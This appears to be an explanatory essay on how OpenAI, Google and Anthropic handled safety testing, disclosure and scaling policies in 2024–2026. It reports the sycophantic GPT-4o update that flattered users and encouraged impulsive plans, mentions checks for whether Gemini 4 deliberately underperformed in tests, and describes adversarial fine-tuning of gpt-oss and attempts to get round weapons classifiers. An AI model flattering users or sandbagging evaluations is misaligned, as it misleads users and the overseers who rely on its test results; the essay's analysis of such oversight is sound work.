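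The team had also agreed on a fallback plan in April with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible, because testers are more likely to report bad news, and executives to accept it, when it won't ruin the launch. The plan also shows that OpenAI thought the tests could change which version it launched in May, but that only a much worse surprise would change the date. OpenAI did hold back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work, and delayed the voice mode until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

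The people who tested o3 were angrier. One said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the change "a recipe for disaster". Another told the Financial Times that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Testers also said OpenAI sometimes evaluated less advanced versions than the ones it released, or relied on an earlier model's results instead of testing the new one. Kokotajlo complained in the same coverage that the companies were "all in a rush", although he had left OpenAI a year earlier and could not have seen the o3 tests.

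### Was the shorter testing worse?

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also pointed to automated tools and said that it tested near-final versions of its models. In its new framework, published four days after the story, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that could keep up.

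Part of this is surely right. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model and score the answers overnight, and a tester who needed a month to do the same job in 2022 was not being more careful. But version 2 describes the automated tests as measuring proxies, or approximate signs of a dangerous ability, and relies on slower expert studies to check that they are the right signs. Experts need time to think of attacks, and a laboratory study of whether novices can carry out a biological procedure takes as long as the procedure itself.

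Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, which is the most worrying detail in the Financial Times story. Suppose, for illustration, that testers have an even chance of finding such an ability within two months, with the same chance each day. They would find it about 88% of the time in six months, but only about 8% of the time in one week. Automation would have to make the whole search about 26 times faster for a week to be as good as six months. It could plausibly speed up testing with a set of written questions that much, but it is very hard to believe it could do the same for people inventing new attacks.

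OpenAI could settle much of this by experiment. It could give a new team six months with a model that had already passed the short tests, and publish any findings that would have changed its rating. It could also secretly train a model to have a dangerous ability and see how often the short tests detected it. The dates of the testers' discoveries would also help. A longer test would add little if nearly all the discoveries came in the first few days, but if testers were still making them at the deadline, the test was too short. The lack of a disaster after o3's release is weak evidence either way, because there would usually be none even if the testing were careless.

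Outsiders also need a safety report to examine. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". Earlier that year, it had released Deep Research, a web research tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that called it a frontier model. OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release, but it decides which releases count as frontier.

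### The people who left in 2024

Jan Leike resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He and Sutskever had led Superalignment, a team that OpenAI created in July 2023 to prevent catastrophe from AI far more capable than people. On X he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to this work but never delivered it, according to sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so a sceptic could question his motives. But the claim about computing power is specific and concerns a public promise, and OpenAI could easily have refuted it with figures if it were false.

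William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so his account suggests the problem began before that launch.

Few people had heard such criticism before, partly because of OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and expected to lose his. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Some people who left before that month may have stayed silent to avoid losing their shares.

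In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous ways of raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They wanted the public to be able to find out if a company released a dangerous model, but they did not accuse any company of having done so.

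Miles Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's staged release, resigned in October after more than six years. He was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, and the company disbanded his team when he left. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and said he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. He also warned that treating AI as a contest with China that only one side could win would make companies more likely to cut corners. Because his statement covers every lab, it is less damaging to OpenAI than Leike's but harder to dismiss as a grudge.

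An anonymous former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". The framework was supposed to make its reports and decisions visible inside the company. If an interested employee could not follow them, the staff were a weaker check on management than the framework suggests.

The Preparedness team kept losing its leaders. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role the following spring to work on healthcare. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this, saying that research leaders for each area of risk now reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams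 now handle separate risks, so the dispute is partly about what to call the change. Placing testers beside the engineers who build a model can make their warnings more practical, but it can also leave nobody with both a full view of the risks and the standing to object.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained one faulty release in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of the framework, it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which OpenAI later recognised as a danger to people's mental health.

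Before the update launched, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI went ahead with the update because of positive A/B test results, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the case. Users noticed the flattery almost at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, as a quick fix. By 29 April it was withdrawing the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

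The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' impressions. That seems right, and the A/B test was an especially bad guide. People tend to like being agreed with, at least for a few days, so a sycophantic model will do well on a test of whether users like it. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in training the update, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It had thus used users' approval both to train the model and to test it, so the test missed the same problem as the training.

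More time would not necessarily have helped, because the testers had already sensed the problem and another month of the same evaluations would probably have produced more good scores. The Preparedness Framework was also unlikely to stop the update. Version 2 covers small updates only when they bring an unexpected jump in ability, and OpenAI had just removed persuasion, the category closest to this fault, from the framework.

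Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI changed its rules afterwards so that it would treat problems in a model's behaviour like any other safety risk and let them block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. This gives testers who have a bad feeling about a model some formal standing, which Google's reviewers had lacked with Bard. The rule still doesn't set how many testers must be uneasy to block a launch, so an executive with good test results and a launch date will be tempted to decide that a few are not enough.

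### The open-weight model of summer 2025

The update did limited damage because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could withdraw it in days. That summer the company was preparing a model it would be unable to withdraw, its first general-purpose language model with public weights since GPT-2. It had already postponed the launch once. In July, a week before the new date, Altman announced that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model "phenomenal" but pointed out that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

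Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, saw the delay as a sign that OpenAI was finding it hard to keep up with Chinese companies that were already publishing their weights. By the standard Toner and her co-authors had proposed, publicly postponing a finished product at a late stage is a fairly good signal of concern for safety, although outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the product was finished.

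OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The same day, it published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), a study of deliberate misuse. The researchers acted as an attacker with the weights and plenty of skill and computing power. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests in which players break into a system to find hidden text. They compared these versions with other companies' open models and OpenAI's closed ones.

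This was the kind of test on fine-tuned models that Adler had accused OpenAI of abandoning. Version 2 keeps it for models whose weights the company will publish, and here OpenAI ran it and waited for the results. Even after the harmful training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. The researchers wrote that these findings contributed to the decision to release.

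The study is much stronger evidence than a week of questioning a model that refuses to answer, but it has two weaknesses. Attackers can keep improving their methods for years, while the researchers could use only the methods of 2025. The comparison with o3 is also reassuring only if OpenAI had rated o3 correctly, and that rating was based on tests that some of the testers had called reckless.

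## Google ships Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report

In the spring of 2025, while OpenAI was cutting the time for safety tests, Google was slow to publish the results of its own. On 25 March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, though it called the model its most intelligent. Google had promised governments in 2023 and 2024 that it would report on the safety of its models. It eventually published a report on this one, so the argument was about how soon a report is due and whether a company can postpone it by calling a release experimental.

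### From launch to full report

At first, only subscribers paying $19.99 a month could use the model in the Gemini app. Four days later Google gave it to everyone with a free account, which 9to5Google called rather unexpected. Google said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Within weeks it was also selling developers a "public preview" with higher usage limits, which it announced in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

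| 2025 | What Google did | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", with no model card | – |
| 29 March | Opened it to all free users of the Gemini app | 4 days |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that a safety report was "forthcoming" | 8 days |
| 16 April | Published a short model card | 22 days |
| 28 April | Expanded the card to 17 pages, with results on dangerous capabilities | 34 days |
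| 17 June | Made the model generally available | 84 days |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report | About three months |

A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Development evaluations track a model during training. In assurance evaluations, staff outside the development team check whether the model breaks Google's content rules, such as those on hate speech and child safety. The spokesperson did not mention tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that covers weapons, hacking and other severe dangers.

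The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published a card because the model was an "experimental" release. She said Google would publish one when it launched the production version, and in the meantime wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. TIME pointed out that Google had already given the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

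The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mostly covered the model's performance. Its short safety section compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on ordinary content rules. The card included no results on dangerous capabilities, but Google said a separate report on them was "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager". He said Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have finished them but now be publishing results only once a model was available to all its users. Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would release a fuller report "once per model family".

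### What the missing results contained

In the 9 May version of the card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The model answered questions about weapons accurately and in detail, but did not consistently get a person with few resources past the hardest stages. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

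Gemini 2.5 Pro did, however, cross Google's alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Google could no longer assume this for cyberattacks, so it decided to test more often and speed up its safeguards. It also repeated some of the hacking tests on the updated model it released in May, which stayed below the critical level too.

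This method bears on Bankston's first explanation. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, so under its own rules it could reasonably have released 2.5 based on those earlier results. The April card listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the work done "prior to release". In the May version, Google dropped those words and described the framework tests in a separate section, without saying when it had run them. The change may only be an edit for clarity, but it leaves Bankston's question open.

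The model was probably not dangerous by Google's standard. But the hacking alert, the result that most deserved outside attention, became public no earlier than 28 April, after people had been using the model for over a month.

The two versions of the card also give different results for the same model. In April, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules on images 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, the improvement was only 0.8 points, and the gain in following instructions safely had fallen from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google explained that it had improved its evaluations. That is a legitimate reason, but it means that a few percentages in a short card are weak evidence of safety when the company doesn't explain how it measured them.

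### Did Google break its pledges?

The White House commitments of 2023 apply to models beyond the current frontier and make no exception for experimental releases. Google had boasted that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it would struggle to argue that the model was out of scope. Nolan and Kahn thought it was almost certainly in scope. But the commitments set no deadline, so Google could publish its report in April without violating them, although the first model card lacked the expected results on dangerous capabilities and adversarial testing. The 28 April update largely corrected this.

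Google's label matters more under the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies agreed to assess risks before "deploying" a model. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives 17 June as the date of general availability. If Google deployed the model then, the first card came out 62 days before deployment, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also received the model beforehand. If Google deployed it on 25 March, the card was 22 days late and the institute received the model only after the public did.

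An ordinary reader would date the release to March, since the risk from a model depends on who can use it and what it can do. Doshi's explanation is much less convincing for a model that Google opened to everyone after four days, and soon charged developers to use, than it would be for one released to a few thousand informed testers. Google had also labeled Bard experimental in 2023.

The definition of *general availability* could matter more in future, because Google DeepMind has promised only that a governance body will approve a safety case before that stage. Read literally, the promise might let Google release a model with critical capabilities to hundreds of millions of people as an experiment without that approval. This did not happen with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was below the critical levels.

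Even if the March release counts as deployment, Google did not clearly break its Seoul promise to assess risks first. Google said it had tested the model, and the commitments ask companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by the campaign group PauseAI, therefore accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that promise.

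PauseAI has a better case on a different Seoul promise, to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Reporters asked Google in April whether the UK institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer. The 28 April update mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google did not give details until August, when it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute after the launch, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google could again reply that the promise has no deadline, but leaving a direct question unanswered for more than four months hardly counts as explaining.

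### The letter from Parliament

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports, they asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
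- publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for every future release;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, and give the dates of their tests.

Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". The statement was true, but Google did not indicate that UK AISI's checks had come after the release.

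Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report when the brakes don't work. The comparison is unfair if, as Google maintained, it had tested the model and only failed to publish the results. The parliamentarians' demand for a definition of deployment was more useful, because a definition would have settled most of the dispute and required little effort from Google.

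Google was not the only lab to release a product without a safety report. OpenAI's report for Deep Research also came 22 days after the product, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published none for Grok 4, released that July. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. He concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation.

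### The Principles lose their prohibitions

Seven weeks before the launch, Google had rewritten the AI Principles that had guided its reviews since 2018. It removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. According to *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, this reversed Google's commitment to limit its military work to non-lethal uses such as logistics and medicine.

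Google's *AI Principles* used to list seven objectives and four prohibitions. They now have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The introduction now includes James Manyika's 2023 phrase about being "both bold and responsible". The principles no longer name any prohibited uses, though Google still promises human oversight, testing and safeguards, and says that these should align with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

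The change affects ordinary chatbots less than it seems to. Google still weighs benefits against risks in nearly the same words, but the test now appears under "bold innovation", where it describes what the company will develop and deploy. Google has also dropped the instruction to consider how widely people would use a technology and whether it was already generally available.

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) justified the revision by the growth of AI since 2018. Few people used AI then, but billions now used it daily, and the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had developed their own frameworks. In the announcement, *Responsible AI*, Manyika and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, also described a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should win it. The growth of AI explains why Google wanted broader principles,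 but it doesn't explain well why Google removed a ban on weapons. The argument about democracies explains that change much better.

Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company was erasing the work of ethics researchers and activists, and would probably now deploy technology that could kill people. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told WIRED that Google had made the change without input from employees or the public. Both were mainly concerned with military uses, and neither discussed how Google would release its chatbots.

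In its 2025 progress report, Google also wrote that it publishes model cards for its "most capable models" and "regularly" publishes cards and technical reports, but it did not promise to publish them at launch.

### Caution about research papers

On 1 April 2025, a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers before publication. The newspaper cited seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and the company could hold back some papers for six months (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025)). The embargo applied to "strategic" work on generative AI.

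Google researchers published the transformer paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. One current Google researcher could not imagine the company releasing the paper today. A former researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* said the company now cared more about products and "less about getting research results out for the general public good".

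According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the changes saved researchers effort by telling them early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. This is a reasonable defence of having clear rules, but it doesn't address whether the rules serve safety or Google's lead over its rivals.

A delay can serve both safety and commercial interests. If a paper explains how to make a model much better at hacking, holding it for six months slows down both criminals and OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell from the delay alone which of them the company was worried about. The choice of which papers to delay is more revealing. A lab concerned with safety would delay work that helps attackers, even if it had no commercial value, and would readily publish its own model's ordinary failures.

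Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. Publishing a poor result for Gemini seems unlikely to endanger anyone. The researchers said DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is less clear, because attackers could exploit such weaknesses, and security researchers often give a company time to fix a fault before they publish it. The accounts suggest that competition was the main reason, but they all come from unnamed scientists, and researchers whose papers a company has blocked have some reason to resent it.

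Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google had disbanded the AlphaFold team while overhauling its research strategy.

In the spring of 2025, Google was holding back papers for longer while releasing a model before its safety report. Both choices helped it compete. Under a policy based on caution, Google would more naturally have delayed the model until the report was ready.

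### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google did better with its next generation. It launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the date listed for the model's card in Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*. Google says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it released a report on severe risks with the model, explaining why it judged the model safe to deploy. Google also gave the UK institute early access and named three of its independent evaluators. These steps met much of what the parliamentarians had asked for, though Google had not committed to a timeline for future models.

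The Gemini 4 Argon model card and Dragan and Popa's (2026) safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, are both dated 13 October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out the same day or later that month. It has sections on independent testing, a trusted access programme, and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them. The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had nothing comparable.

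Gemini 4 Carbon is a less clear case. Google announced it on 28 October as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). On 23 November, Google's index still had no card for Carbon, although it had one for a different model dated 5 November. An index can lag behind the documents it lists, so the missing entry does not prove that Google released Carbon without a card.

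The index is also a poor way to check whether Google published a card on time, because it gives only the latest date for each card. It lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under 27 June 2025, so a reader who relied on it would not learn about the April cards or the 22 days when the model had no card. Google could fix this by listing each model's release date beside the date of its first card.

In 2018 Google called its Principles "concrete standards that will actively govern" its work. In February 2026 it described them as "north star standards" that guide research, products and business decisions (Richardson and King 2026, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*). The newer description is probably more accurate, since specific decisions now depend on the Frontier Safety Framework and on a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases.

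Google also writes in the 2026 report that responsibility includes "enabling broad access to these tools", as well as preventing bad outcomes. This is partly right, because people who can't use a helpful model lose out. But it also means Google can count a fast launch as responsible in itself. A reviewer who wanted to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro from free users until the model card was ready would have been arguing against part of the company's definition of responsibility.

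## Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Google's Principles didn't specify any test result that would stop a launch. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tried to specify such results in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework any large lab put into practice. For more than two years, Anthropic promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it withdrew most of that promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

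### The policy as first written

The policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below it, and Anthropic had to apply the next level's safeguards if a model became too capable in certain areas, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about models that capable.

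When it announced the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this system implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the original a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

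Anthropic hoped the promise would work mostly without an actual pause. A team would have to finish a model's safeguards before launching it, so even people who cared only about the launch would want the safety work done. Anthropic also hoped rivals would copy the policy, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger made the strongest public case for the idea in his October 2023 post "RSPs are pauses done right". He argued that companies should commit in advance to stop at a defined point and resume only after meeting defined safety conditions. He thought this was more achievable than an open-ended pause, but his argument depended on companies keeping those conditions when they became expensive.

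### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

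The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights.

The ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 are the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3. But it wrote in 2026 that it had been able to introduce these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, so the Opus 4 release did not show whether the company would give up a valuable launch to keep its promise.

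Anthropic had also loosened the requirement eight days before the launch, when version 2.2 took effect. That version no longer required ASL-3 security to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a weapons-maker was more likely to trick the model through its normal interface than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. The argument is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have accepted it without a launch approaching.

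The safeguards also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic introduced the classifiers. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous customers to be planning an attack, but 133 million conversations is a lot for a company to leave unprotected by mistake. The gap became public because Anthropic disclosed it in a report that the 2026 version of the policy required.

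### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic had expected its tests to show fairly clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but it found what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

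The company had also hoped that governments would act by the time models reached the higher levels, but it complained that US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. Some of the safeguards it expected to need also looked impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

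Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and openly changed its promise instead. That was more honest than leaving an empty promise in place, but it also removed a constraint before complying became burdensome.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, gives another reason. If one developer paused development to build safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

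### What version 3.0 contains

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference matters most for more dangerous models. For AI that could help well-funded teams create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, study the most likely routes to such weapons and share its findings with policymakers. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that attackers, even those skilled enough to steal a well-protected model, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic can carry out its own plan without being able to make that argument.

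A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

One of these goals, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's weapons classifiers by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of Anthropic's outside bug hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared an automated system with outsiders' work between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Unlike most company principles, the goal was specific enough for Anthropic to fail it, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

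Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report. If Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the report.

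Anthropic does not publish the reports with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it only has to publish a discussion of how that model changes the earlier analysis.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions so large that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They see a nearly complete report and may publish criticism as long as it omits confidential details. In February Anthropic said that none of its current models required such a review, but that it was running trials.

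### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
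| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost or less | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise to delay therefore applies when Anthropic is far ahead, or when everyone near the front is careful. It doesn't apply if one careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation and the one Anthropic says it fears. Anthropic also needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about what competitors are doing in private, and it warns in the appendix that it often won't have enough information.

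OpenAI's competitor clause requires its safeguards unless a careless rival gives the company a reason to lower them. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to delay only if its competitors meet certain conditions, so uncertainty about rivals favours continuing. Under version 2 of Anthropic's earlier policy, the default was to stop, though a footnote said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

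Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover. This makes clear that Anthropic is free to be more cautious than it has promised, as it was that month when it withheld Mythos Preview. But the addition doesn't restore the old promise, because the company could strongly consider a pause and still decide against it.

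Version 3.2, later that month, let the Trust request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological weapons. A model used to cross it if it could significantly help a capable team, but now it has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts. The company presented this as a better description of the danger, though it also looks like a harder standard to meet.

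Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to show the rest a lightly redacted version. It explained that it was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive. The change means fewer people could notice if a public report left out something important.

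### Karnofsky and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended version 3.0 in a post he marked as his own views. He argued that the old policy had discouraged staff from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

If a test result is ambiguous, and calling it a crossing would halt the company's most important project for a year, everyone involved has a reason to ask for one more test or to read the definition more narrowly. This pressure grows with the disruption that declaring a crossing would cause. Opus 4 is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic acted on an ambiguous result, but the safeguards were nearly ready and affordable. The pressure would have been much stronger at ASL-4.

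Karnofsky also argued that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. This is a version of the influence argument that every lab can make, and it works better against a long pause than a short one. Even if no other lab joins, a pause does some good, because attackers can't use a model that the company hasn't released and thieves can't steal one that it hasn't trained. An expensive pause would also give governments unusually good evidence that a lab believed its own warnings. Anthropic had once hoped that its thresholds would persuade others to act, and giving up the pause makes that harder.

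Critics in the same discussion were less concerned with whether a pause would work than with what Anthropic had led people to believe. One wrote that employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding. Outsiders cannot check exactly what the employees said, or whether they mentioned that the company could amend the policy. But public statements could also have given him this impression. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy such models without adequate safeguards, and Hubinger had told readers it was a kind of pause. People may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it to others, partly on that basis.

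This complaint stands despite Karnofsky's arguments, because whoever makes a promise can still owe something to those who relied on it, even if the promise turns out to be unwise. Anthropic published its reasons and a full list of changes, which is a good start. It would have owed less of an explanation if it had said more prominently in 2023 that it might drop the pause unless rivals made similar promises.

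### Can a company commit itself to a policy it can rewrite?

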